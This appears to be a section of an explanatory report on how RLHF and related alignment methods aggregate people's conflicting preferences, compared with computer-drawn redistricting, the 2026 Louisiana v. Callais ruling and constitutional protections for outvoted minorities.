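The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They choose the scores so that σ(r_A − r_B) matches as closely as possible the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, where σ is the same S-shaped curve that turned coins into votes for the simulated citizens. If 60% of people prefer A, its score must be higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to give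 high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, merges the two stages but aims at the same result.

The scores don't record who preferred what. A gap of 0.41 could come from people who all lean slightly towards A, or from 60% who always prefer A and 40% who never do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward as belonging to a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices.

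### Why the reward differs from a majority vote

When raters compare more than two answers, the scores need not follow majority rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove that the scores rank answers by their Borda score if there is unlimited data and each answer can have its own score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival.

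Suppose the nine citizens rate a language model's suggestions, and each still prefers whatever gives them more coins. The model suggests the five-way split, the common project and the fallback equally often.

| Suggestion | Citizens who prefer it to the split | To the project | To the fallback | Total | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way split | | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Common project | 4 | | 9 | 13 | 1 |
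| Fallback | 4 | 0 | | 4 | 0 |

Majority rule selects the split, which wins both of its head-to-head votes. But the project has the highest Borda score, so pooled training gives it the highest reward. Like a vote-share reward, the Borda score counts every preference, and the project's 9–0 win over the fallback outweighs its 5–4 loss to the split. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda generally favours widely acceptable answers over answers that a narrow majority supports and others strongly oppose. Critics object that it also favours bland answers.

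Many developers lose this protection because they regard disagreement as noise and replace the raters' individual choices with a single majority label before fitting the scores. The scores then rank answers by the number of head-to-head votes they win, so the split ranks first again.

The result also depends on how often the model suggests each option. If it rarely suggests the fallback, raters mostly compare the split with the project, and the split wins those comparisons 5 to 4. Once the fallback makes up less than a ninth of the suggestions, the split has the higher Borda score, even though no citizen's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of an answer can shift the scores this way, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same idea.

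A real reward model also can't set each answer's score independently, because it has to score answers nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this limit can make a simple reward model rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

### How a 60% majority gets its answer 98% of the time

The second stage of training magnifies any lead in the scores. In theory, the probability that the trained model gives an answer is proportional to

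starting probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the weight on the penalty for leaving the starting model. With two answers, this becomes

trained odds = starting odds × (majority share ÷ minority share)^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often, 60% of people prefer the first, and β is 0.1. The odds that a person prefers the first answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The trained model's odds of giving that answer are 1.5 to the power 10, about 58 to 1, so the majority's answer appears about 98% of the time.

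*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derived this majority amplification and reported that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

| People who prefer the first answer | How often it appears, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
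| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At the low end of the usual range, even a bare majority of 51% almost always gets its answer. With no penalty, the top-scoring answer appears every time, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. The starting model can soften the effect. If it gave the minority's answer 99% of the time, training with a 60% majority and β at 0.1 would raise the majority's answer to only 37%.

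Amplification can also help people who would lose a majority vote. When the nine citizens rate all three suggestions equally often, the project scores highest. With β at 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to make each suggestion would end up suggesting the project more than 99% of the time. Training may likewise favor an answer that sets out both sides of a dispute, if most people on each side find it acceptable.

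Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control how varied the answers are without changing how strongly the starting model influences them. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and people prefer one 60% to 40%, one setting makes the trained model give them in that same ratio. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on a public set of comparisons and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Their method generally gave more variety for a given loss of quality than the usual technique of making each word choice more random. Quality still fell as variety rose, and they got the best results between standard training and proportional answers.

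These experiments measured variety, not whether any group felt better served. Raters in one of the datasets disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random noise. Pooled comparisons can't show whether a minority's choices are mostly mistakes or reflect a different religion or view of fairness. Amplifying the majority corrects the choices that are mistakes, but it also nearly eliminates the minority's actual views from the model's output.

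A group can also do badly without being outnumbered. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, split equally into groups that preferred short, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted one group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' only 40% to 41%, which is worse than chance. Fitting a separate reward model to each cluster of similar raters raised the three figures to between 64% and 73%. The paper labels the best-served group the majority, but each group had 20 members, so group size can't explain the gap.

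The choice of raters also matters, because a view held by most raters may be a minority view among the public. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) selected 145 raters who roughly matched the US adult population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They used 75 principles drawn from a separate representative panel of Americans to test Llama models, and those trained on the 145 raters' choices followed the principles better than those trained on the whole pool of raters. Although a representative panel gives each group its proper share of the ratings, in the two-answer example the model would still give the preferred answer of a group with 40% of the ratings only 2% of the time.

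### When a good average hides a neglected group

Amplification can raise average welfare. Suppose each person in the 60–40 example gets one unit of welfare from the answer they prefer and none from the other. If the model gave the two answers in proportion to their support, people would average 0.52 units. If it gave the majority's answer 98% of the time, they would average just under 0.60, which is the maximum for a model that treats all users alike, but the minority's average would fall from 0.40 to 0.02.

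Researchers measure a training method's average performance by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the 60–40 example the ratio is about 1.006, so the method looks nearly perfect even though 40% of people almost never get the answer they want.

The ratio can be much worse when some people feel more strongly than others. Gölz and colleagues measure each person's welfare from 0 to 1 and model choices between answers with a logistic rule of sharpness k (1/s in the notation for simulated voters). Suppose k is 10, and 32% of people get 1 unit from answer A and nothing from answer B. The other 68% get 0.1 units from B and nothing from A. The first group almost always chooses A, while the second cares less and chooses B only 73% of the time. Each answer therefore wins about half the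 comparisons, just as if everyone were indifferent, but A produces nearly five times as much welfare on average.

Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion much below k/2 when k is large and there are many possible answers. For k = 10, a method may therefore deliver only a fifth of the best achievable welfare. More comparisons per person can help, but only if the method analyzes each person's answers together. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people.

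Nash learning from human feedback achieves the k/2 bound. It trains a model so that no rival model's answers would win more than half of all comparisons against its own. Laslier and Picard's parties similarly choose promises that no rival can beat on average. RLHF has a higher worst-case distortion, at least about k for large k, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

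The example behind the exponential result has three answers. Most people love answer C, get a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the starting model almost never gives it, and the penalty keeps it rare. The choice is effectively between A and B, which raters have seldom compared directly. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because the minority prefers B to C, so training settles on B. High distortion is therefore a different problem from majority tyranny, since the method here favours a tiny minority over almost everyone else.

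In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the starting model gives. They found that, without the mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and according to its plain-language summary, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The pessimistic result is therefore less worrying for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers than for those who reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

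Neither result protects a minority, because both concern the average. Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee, but if one answer wins every head-to-head vote and there is no penalty, it gives that answer every time, which for the nine citizens is the five-way split. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a related gap in RLHF. When training settles, giving more weight to some sources of comparisons could still raise total welfare, and giving more to others could lower it. Training ensures only that these effects cancel out on average.

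### Guarantees for each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group on a list. The groups may overlap, so one user might be a woman, a parent and a coffee expert. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of her groups' mixes. It adjusts the mixes after every comparison until no single mix would be much more popular, on average, with any listed group. Each group's distortion then approaches the bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population, and can be close to 1 if the group's members share a favourite answer.

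Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, then checked the results for six overlapping groups, including the whole population, using ratings from people left out of training. Under the method, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 (lower is better), compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, with no training. Ordinary Nash learning on the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups, so the worst-served group would have been better off without it.

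To use the method, someone must specify in advance which groups matter and who belongs to them, and small groups require more data. An outvoted minority that nobody listed, such as people living under a new flight path, gets no guarantee. An unusual member of a listed group gets none either, because the guarantee covers the group's average.

The method also works by giving different people different answers. A chatbot can adapt its advice to each user, but people usually live under the same tax law or flight path. When a policy has to be the same for everyone, the method can't satisfy one group without affecting the others.

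### Systems that write consensus statements

Some language models are designed to write one statement that a whole group can support, so dissenters' views bear more directly on what they write. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in Britain for written opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on that member's own opinion, and the system chose the statement with the highest predicted approval across the group.

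Unlike pooled training, this method keeps each person's views separate until the last step. Participants preferred the model's statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. So the model was drawing on the group's particular opinions, and wasn't just writing something vague enough for anyone to accept.

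They also compared maximizing average approval with maximizing the approval of the least satisfied member. The choice made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest level of agreement. Perhaps the 16 candidate statements were too similar for the choice to matter, or perhaps a good statement can please nearly everyone in a small group.

The Habermas Machine lets dissenters criticize a group statement and then revises it in response. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. The system drafts several statements, and the group members rank them and privately write criticisms of the winner. The system then uses the criticisms to write new versions, which the members also rank. To choose statements, it predicts how each member would rank them and combines the predictions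 using a voting rule that near-copies can't distort, which avoids one of Borda's weaknesses.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, even though the mediators could earn a generous bonus for writing the preferred statement. They chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that ignored them, so participants didn't prefer the revised statement only because it came later.

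Tessler and colleagues' analysis of the text suggests that revision gave dissenters more influence. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that minority opinions influenced the first statements roughly in proportion to the minority's size, and had more weight in the statements revised after criticism. A plausible explanation is that people in the minority had more to object to in the first draft. Outside judges, however, saw no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view, and thought the machine captured the majority view better.

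The minority gained influence over the wording, but support for the majority's position also rose after deliberation. Groups did not move closer together when people only read one another's opinions, without a mediator. The minority may have found the majority's case more persuasive once a statement took their objections seriously. A well-written compromise may also make people less willing to keep objecting.

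### Does including the minority cost the majority anything?

These systems may have succeeded partly because a majority could accept a sentence about the minority's concerns without giving anything up, as the statements had no direct effect on anybody's taxes or benefits. Riker's reasoning about small coalitions doesn't apply here, since leaving the minority out would not have left the majority with more to share.

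An example from Bakker and colleagues fits this explanation. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. Two thought the limits were mostly fine, while the third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model generated a statement that current limits were appropriate, but that enforcement should be stricter and drivers should be taught how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included the third person's reasons but not the lower limits he wanted.

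Minorities did much worse under majority rule in Fuad Ali's bargaining games, where the plans changed each group's payoff. But the comparison with Bakker and Tessler's systems isn't entirely fair, because those systems aimed for everyone's approval, while each of Ali's language models bargained for one group.

On questions of religion or national identity, where official wording can matter a great deal to both sides, a majority may refuse to endorse even a statement that treats the minority's view as reasonable. The participants in these experiments could have rated a statement lower for conceding too much, but mostly didn't. However, the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive or extremist comments, which may have excluded some of the disputes where concessions are hardest.

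To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the Habermas Machine write a binding plan for dividing real money, and vary how much it costs the majority to meet the minority's objections. If the revised plans still moved money towards the dissenters as that cost rose, the explanation would be the method of collecting private criticisms and predicting each person's response. If only the wording changed, the four citizens facing the five-way split could expect a sympathetic statement but no money.

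## What does computer-drawn redistricting show about optimizing for a majority?

American politicians already use software to build majorities, and the results apply to everyone. Each state elects its members of the House of Representatives from separate districts, and the candidate with the most votes usually wins the district's only seat. States redraw the district boundaries every ten years, after the census, and in most states the legislature controls the process. Gerrymandering means drawing the boundaries for political advantage. Lawsuits and elections have subjected many of these maps to close scrutiny, so redistricting is the best-documented case of people using software to optimize for majorities.

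The proposer in the nine-citizen example chose a policy for a fixed group of voters, whereas a map-drawer takes people's votes as given and chooses which ones to count together.

### Packing and cracking

Suppose 25 voters live in five districts of five. Fifteen support the Purple party and ten support the Orange party. If every district has three Purple voters, Purple wins all five seats by 3 to 2, and the 40% of voters who support Orange elect nobody. Map-drawers call this cracking, which means splitting a group so that it is too small to win any district.

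Orange can do better if it draws the map. It puts three Orange voters in each of three districts and crowds most of the Purple voters into the other two. This crowding is called packing. Purple wins those two districts easily, but its extra votes there don't gain it any seats, and Orange takes three of the five.

| Map | Purple voters in each district | Purple seats | Orange seats |
|---|---|---|---|
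| Purple cracks Orange | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Each party has its own districts | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange packs Purple | 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 |

Orange needs only nine of its ten voters for this, or 36% of the electorate. A party can control the legislature with a bare majority of the districts and a bare majority of the voters in each. With n districts of m voters, both odd numbers, the share it needs is

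(n + 1)/(2n) × (m + 1)/(2m) = ¼ × (1 + 1/n) × (1 + 1/m)

For five districts of five voters, this is ¼ × 1.2 × 1.2, or 36%. For 101 districts of 101 voters, it is 25.5%. As the numbers grow, it approaches a quarter, or half the voters in half the districts.

Each district that Orange wins contains a minimal winning coalition, with just enough Orange voters to win. Riker argued that each unneeded supporter reduces the winners' gains. In redistricting, an unneeded supporter is a voter who could have helped Orange win a neighboring district.

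Thin majorities are also fragile. Suppose a party has 55% of the vote in a state with ten districts. By spreading its supporters evenly, it can win all ten seats by 55 to 45, but if its share then falls 6 points everywhere, it loses all ten. A more cautious map would concede three districts, leaving the party 30% of the vote there and about 66% in the other seven. It would still win those seven after the same swing. A gerrymander that backfires on its makers is called a "dummymander".

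### How software draws a map

Precincts are the small areas in which officials count votes. A five-by-five grid of precincts can be divided into five connected districts of five precincts each in 4,006 ways. For a nine-by-nine grid and nine districts, the number is over 700 trillion. Real states have thousands of precincts, so no computer can list every map, and researchers take samples.

*Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019) introduced one of the main ways to draw districts by computer. The method treats each precinct as a point linked to its neighbours, and a district as a connected set of points. It starts from any lawful map and repeats four steps.

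1. Pick two neighbouring districts at random and merge them.
2. Draw a random tree through the merged area, which is a set of links that connects every precinct without forming a loop. Cutting any link in a tree leaves two connected pieces.
3. Find a link that would leave pieces of nearly equal population, and cut it. If there isn't one, draw another tree.
4. Keep the result if it satisfies the other rules, such as limits on splitting counties.

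On the five-by-five grid, the merged area has ten precincts joined by nine links, and the cut must leave five precincts on each side. The process is a Markov chain because each new map depends only on the previous map and chance. Earlier chains moved one precinct at a time across a boundary, so they took far longer to reach a very different map.

These maps are random, but they aren't all equally likely. A compact area has more possible trees than a long, thin one, so the method favours compact districts. Someone who thinks a fair map should follow a river valley or keep a scattered community together could reasonably object to this.

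A small change makes the random walk search for a particular kind of map. In *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts* (2020), Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues looked for maps with as many majority-minority districts as possible, meaning districts where members of a minority group make up more than half of the relevant population. Their program takes a short burst of random steps, then starts again from the map with the most such districts. This worked better than a biased random walk, which favours steps that increase the number of these districts. One likely reason is that the program can pass through worse maps within a burst on the way to a better one.

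Cannon and colleagues were looking for ways to give minority voters more representation. Someone could use the same random steps and restarts to search for a partisan gerrymander by counting one party's seats instead of minority districts.

### Measuring a gerrymander against neutral maps

A lopsided result doesn't prove that anyone rigged the map. If most of a party's supporters live in a few cities, almost any set of compact districts may pack them together. To account for this, researchers generate an ensemble, a large sample of lawful maps drawn without regard to party, and apply the same votes to every map. Suppose a party wins eight of 14 seats under most of 5,000 such maps, and 11 under the map the legislature adopted. If only three of the 5,000 give it 11 or more, geography is a poor explanation for the extra seats.

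Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, made this comparison for the House maps that followed the 2020 census. They found that both parties had gerrymandered in many states, but most of the effects cancelled out nationally, leaving Republicans with about two extra seats on average. Apart from gerrymandering, geography and the states' redistricting rules also gave Republicans a moderate advantage.

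The figure of two seats out of 435 understates the harm because it measures only the balance between the parties. Gerrymanders in two states can cancel out in that figure and still leave outvoted minorities in both. If Texas splits a Democratic city among several districts and California does the same to a Republican suburb, the California map does not give the Texas Democrats a local representative.

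Both parties' gerrymanders reduce electoral competition, so their effects on it don't cancel out in the same way. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025) counts the House districts with an expected margin of less than five percentage points.

| Redistricting cycle | Close districts under neutral maps | Close districts under the adopted maps |
|---|---|---|
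| 2010 | about 67 | 47 |
| 2020 | 50 | 34 |

Even under neutral maps, the number of close districts fell by about 17 between the two cycles, because Democrats and Republicans increasingly lived in different places. Gerrymandering removed another 20 close districts in the first cycle and 16 in the second. Kenny and colleagues found that gerrymandering also makes the House less responsive to changes in the national vote. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, parties compete for people whose votes might change the result, and gerrymandering leaves fewer districts with such voters.

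### The Voting Rights Act and race-blind maps

American law has treated cracking differently when it divides a racial minority. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but Southern states evaded it with literacy tests, poll taxes and other rules that did not mention race. In her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan gives the example of Louisiana, where the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

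The Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed most of these barriers. Some states then drew districts in which Black citizens could vote but could not elect anyone. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that people challenging such practices had to prove that officials intended to discriminate. Congress responded in 1982 by amending Section 2 of the Act, which now forbids practices that leave minority voters with "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect representatives of their choice. The section also says that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population.

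From 1986, courts applied a test from *Thornburg v. Gingles*. Minority voters had to show that they were numerous and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, that they mostly supported the same candidates, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat those candidates. If they showed all three, the court examined local history and conditions before deciding. The test therefore applied where a bloc majority regularly outvoted the same people, which is also where electoral competition protects minorities least.

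In *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights* (2021), Jowei Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos used a computer to draw random maps of state legislative districts without considering race. In most of the states they examined, these maps typically had fewer districts where minority voters could elect their preferred candidates than the maps then in force.

Moon Duchin, who co-invented the recombination method, and the law professor Douglas Spencer replied that the count was unreliable. They also rejected the assumption that a race-blind map is the standard for fairness.

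Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an opportunity. A minority group might be large enough to help a Democrat win in November but too small to influence which Democrat is on the ballot. In *Computational Redistricting and the Voting Rights Act* (2021), Amariah Becker, Duchin, Dara Gold and Sam Hirsch therefore used districts' voting records, instead of a racial threshold, to judge whether the candidates minority voters preferred would win both the primary and the general election. They demonstrated the method on congressional districts in Texas.

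The dispute was mostly about measurement and what the law should require. Duchin's own work also suggests that ignoring race can leave minorities with fewer districts where they are the majority. She had generated two million race-blind maps of Alabama, and none had two majority-Black districts, although a reasonable map with two is possible.

In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Alabama used Duchin's computer-drawn maps to argue that courts should compare a state's map with the typical number of majority-minority districts in maps drawn without using race. The Supreme Court disagreed because Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act concerns discriminatory effects. Even when a program leaves out race, its other choices may not be neutral. The Court noted that Duchin's maps used old census data and ignored some of Alabama's own redistricting criteria.

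### *Louisiana v. Callais*

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and the state has six House seats. Its 2022 map had one majority-Black district. Black voters sued, and a federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a second. The legislature then drew a map with two. The new district stretched about 250 miles, from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, because the legislature also wanted to protect prominent Republicans, including the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. A different group of voters sued, arguing that this map sorted people by race.

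On April 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them, 6 to 3. A state needs a compelling reason to use race when it draws districts. The Court held that obeying Section 2 can be such a reason, but that Section 2, correctly interpreted, had never required the second district. The map was therefore an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion explains Section 2 by imagining the mapmaker's algorithm. Some settings are compulsory, such as the number of districts and nearly equal populations. The legislature chooses the others, and may decide to keep counties whole, protect incumbents or help a party. Minority voters are then entitled to "whatever opportunity results from the application of the State's combination of permissible criteria". Partisan advantage is a permitted criterion because the Court decided in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal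 courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering.

Under this reading, a state violates Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. In Alito's example, a state's own algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts. If the state rejects all of them, eliminates every such district and can't give a legitimate reason, a court may infer that race was the motive.

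The power of modern computers was one of the Court's reasons for changing the *Gingles* test. Experts can now generate millions of maps while controlling for party, compactness and county lines. If some map would achieve all of a state's legitimate goals with better racial balance, Alito argued, the people suing can easily find it. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore set two conditions for the alternative maps they bring to court:

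- They cannot use race as a criterion for drawing the map.
- The map must meet all of the state's lawful goals as well as the state's own map does, including political goals such as a target number of seats for a party or a safe margin for an incumbent.

They must also show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty doesn't explain. Courts should give much less weight than before to past discrimination and its lasting effects.

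Kagan's dissent begins with an imaginary state of six districts. One is a circle in the middle whose population is 90% Black, and the five around it are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and puts one in each of six new districts. If all the districts have equal populations and the remaining residents of the white districts are Black, Black residents go from 90% of one district to about 23% of each of the six. They can still vote, but can no longer elect the candidates they prefer.

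This would have been a clear violation under the old test. Kagan argues that under the new one, the state only has to say it wants six safe Republican seats. Challengers must then produce another map with six safe Republican seats, and no such map can include a district whose Black majority votes for Democrats.

More computing power doesn't help with that. If Purple's stated goal for the 25 voters is to win all five seats, no map that meets the goal can give Orange a seat. Alito is right that a computer can usually find a suitable alternative if one exists, but the state can choose a goal that rules out every alternative.

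The majority had an argument for accepting this. In many Southern states, race and party overlap so closely that almost any claim about lost Black districts is also a claim about lost Democratic seats. Without a way to separate them, a party could use Section 2 to challenge partisan gerrymanders that federal courts cannot review under *Rucho*. The majority also objected to the assumption that people of the same race think alike. It denied demanding proof of intent and said a strong inference was enough.

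Kagan replied that Congress had chosen in 1982 to judge maps by their results because legislatures can nearly always find a reason that doesn't mention race. Her argument is stronger on what happens to the outvoted, since the Black voters in her example lose their representative whether the legislature was thinking about their race or their party. The majority's argument is about which losses the law should remedy, and it would leave those voters without a remedy in federal court.

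### New maps and a wave election

Some states had begun redrawing their maps before the ruling. In 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to create more Republican seats without waiting for the next census, and California's Democrats responded with their own gerrymander, which voters approved. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) lists nine states with new maps: Alabama, California, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Texas and Utah. Not all changed for partisan reasons. Ohio's constitution required a new map, and Utah's followed a successful lawsuit.

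On May 29, a month after the decision, Louisiana passed a map that eliminated a majority-Black district and was designed to give Republicans another seat, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). A few days later, the headline of an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), reflected a common view at the time.

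In November, Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 2008. Republicans had redrawn some districts in their own favour, and Cameron reports that they lost all nine of those that forecasters rated as toss-ups or leaning Democratic. In Alabama, the legislature had made the district of Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, more Republican, but he won nearly 54% of the vote, according to News From The States' *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026).

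The most dramatic result was in North Carolina, where Republicans had drawn a map that was supposed to give them 11 of the state's 14 seats. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, reported on November 9 that Democrats were on course to win 10. This looks like the ten-district example, in which a party spreads its supporters too thinly and loses many seats in a single swing.

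But whether a gerrymander backfired depends on how the party would have done under the old map in the same election, not just on whether it lost seats. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, concluded that Republicans won several more seats nationally than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new lines helped them in Texas and Florida, while North Carolina may have been a true dummymander. Trende's estimates for some other states were similar. In Tennessee, Republicans gained one seat from the new lines and appeared to have lost another, leaving them no worse off. He expected them to pick up the new seat in Louisiana after runoffs.

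These estimates are uncertain because a new map can change how people behave. Trende points out that the *Callais* decision may have raised Black turnout in some states, and that redrawn districts gave incumbents new voters who didn't know them. Still, the estimates fit what Kosuke Imai, one of Kenny's co-authors, told Cameron before the election. He expected Republicans to do badly, but thought they would have done worse without the new maps.

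NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) reports that the ruling had raised the possibility of a record drop in the number of Black members of Congress, and that Democratic victories such as Figures's helped to prevent one for now. Figures's voters kept him because his party had an unusually good year, and they may lose him in an ordinary year if the district lines stay the same.

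### From districts to policies

Rewarding an AI system for winning a majority is incomplete in the same way as scoring a district map by seats won. Both measures treat a 51-to-49 win the same as a unanimous one and leave out the voters who lost. The 2026 results also show why simulated voters should sometimes swing together, as real ones do. These swings give a system a reason to build wider majorities, but even the map-drawer's cautious option in the ten-district example leaves the opposing party's voters outvoted in seven districts.

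Redistricting is much weaker evidence on whether an AI system would start to exploit minorities without anyone wanting it to. People who gerrymander already want an advantage, and software helped them get it. In 2016 David Lewis, a Republican legislator in North Carolina, openly proposed a map that would elect 10 Republicans and three Democrats, explaining that he didn't think a map that would elect 11 Republicans and two Democrats was possible. A designer who rewards an AI system for winning votes might want only popular policies, and be surprised if the system harms people whose votes aren't needed for a majority.

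The same software has also helped minority voters and opponents of gerrymandering. Cannon and colleagues used their search to find more minority districts, plaintiffs have taken computer-drawn maps to court, and ensembles have exposed gerrymanders by both parties. AI tools that find policies a bare majority would support could likewise find policies that leave nobody worse off. But *Callais* is a warning about the rules for using such tools. If critics of an AI-written policy had to offer an alternative that met all of the proposer's goals, the proposer could make the harm one of those goals. For instance, if nine citizens had 90 coins to share, an operator could require that five particular citizens receive 18 each, and every policy that met this requirement would leave the other four with nothing.

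A bad map also does a different kind of harm from a bad budget. It takes away a group's power to elect a representative, but what the group loses in money or services depends on what the legislature does. Voters whose group is split between districts may still have allies elected elsewhere in the state. The five-way split takes the coins directly, without a further vote.

Districts are also unusually easy to compare with alternatives. A computer can quickly check whether a map's districts are connected and have nearly equal populations, and it can apply recorded votes to every map in an ensemble. For a tax law or a hospital closure, someone would first have to decide which other policies count as reasonable alternatives, then predict how each would affect people.

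## Do constitutional protections for minorities work?

The redistricting cases depended on a single law, but people who write constitutions have tried several ways of restraining majorities. They can make the electorate so large and varied that no single group dominates it. They can also let courts strike down certain laws, raise the share of votes needed for a decision, or give particular groups a veto. These methods protect different people, and researchers have good evidence on only some of the methods.

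### A large and varied electorate

James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, argued for a large republic in *Federalist 10*, a November 1787 essay. He worried about factions, groups with a shared passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the common good. The majority can outvote a small faction, but a faction that is itself a majority can write laws in its own favour, which Madison compared to letting a man judge his own case. He thought a majority would be especially tempted to tax unfairly, because it saves whatever it makes everyone else pay.

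Madison argued that a bigger country has more kinds of interests, so a majority of voters is less likely to share one. If a majority does, its members are scattered and will find it harder to discover one another and act together. He also expected elected representatives to filter the public's demands.

Suppose 40% of a country's people belong to one group, and everyone's town is determined by chance. The group will have a majority in about 27% of towns with nine people, about 2% of towns with 99, and almost no towns with 999. A group that makes up 60% of the country will have a majority in about 73% of the nine-person towns and nearly all of the 999-person towns. Enlarging the electorate therefore protects people from a group that has only a local majority, but makes them more likely to be outvoted by a group that has a national one.

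Finding allies has also become easier since 1787. Software that predicts votes can assemble a majority from people who have never heard of one another, and a single proposal can reach them all.

American ballot measures partly test Madison's argument, because large electorates vote on policies directly rather than through a legislature. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, examined more than three decades of votes on racial discrimination in housing and public accommodations, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three-quarters of the citizen initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

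*Minorities and Direct Legislation* (Hajnal, Gerber and Louch, 2002) used 17 California exit polls from 1978 to 2000, covering 51 propositions on a much wider range of issues, to estimate how often voters of each race were on the winning side. The estimates compare voters who are alike in age, income, ideology and other measured traits.

| Propositions | White | Black | Latino | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
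| All 51 | 62% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| On issues minority voters ranked most important | 59% | 59% | 52% | 59% |
| Six that targeted minorities | 71% | 64% | 40% | 56% |

The two studies are compatible. Gamble selected measures about civil rights, where a majority was most likely to want something at a minority's expense. Only eight of California's 128 propositions since 1970 explicitly targeted racial or ethnic minorities, so they barely affect an average over everything on the ballot.

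The California results also suggest why white voters didn't win everything. They made up nearly four-fifths of the people polled, but on the typical proposition only 61% of them voted the same way. Those 61% were about 48% of all voters, not quite enough to win alone. Madison hoped for this kind of disagreement within a majority.

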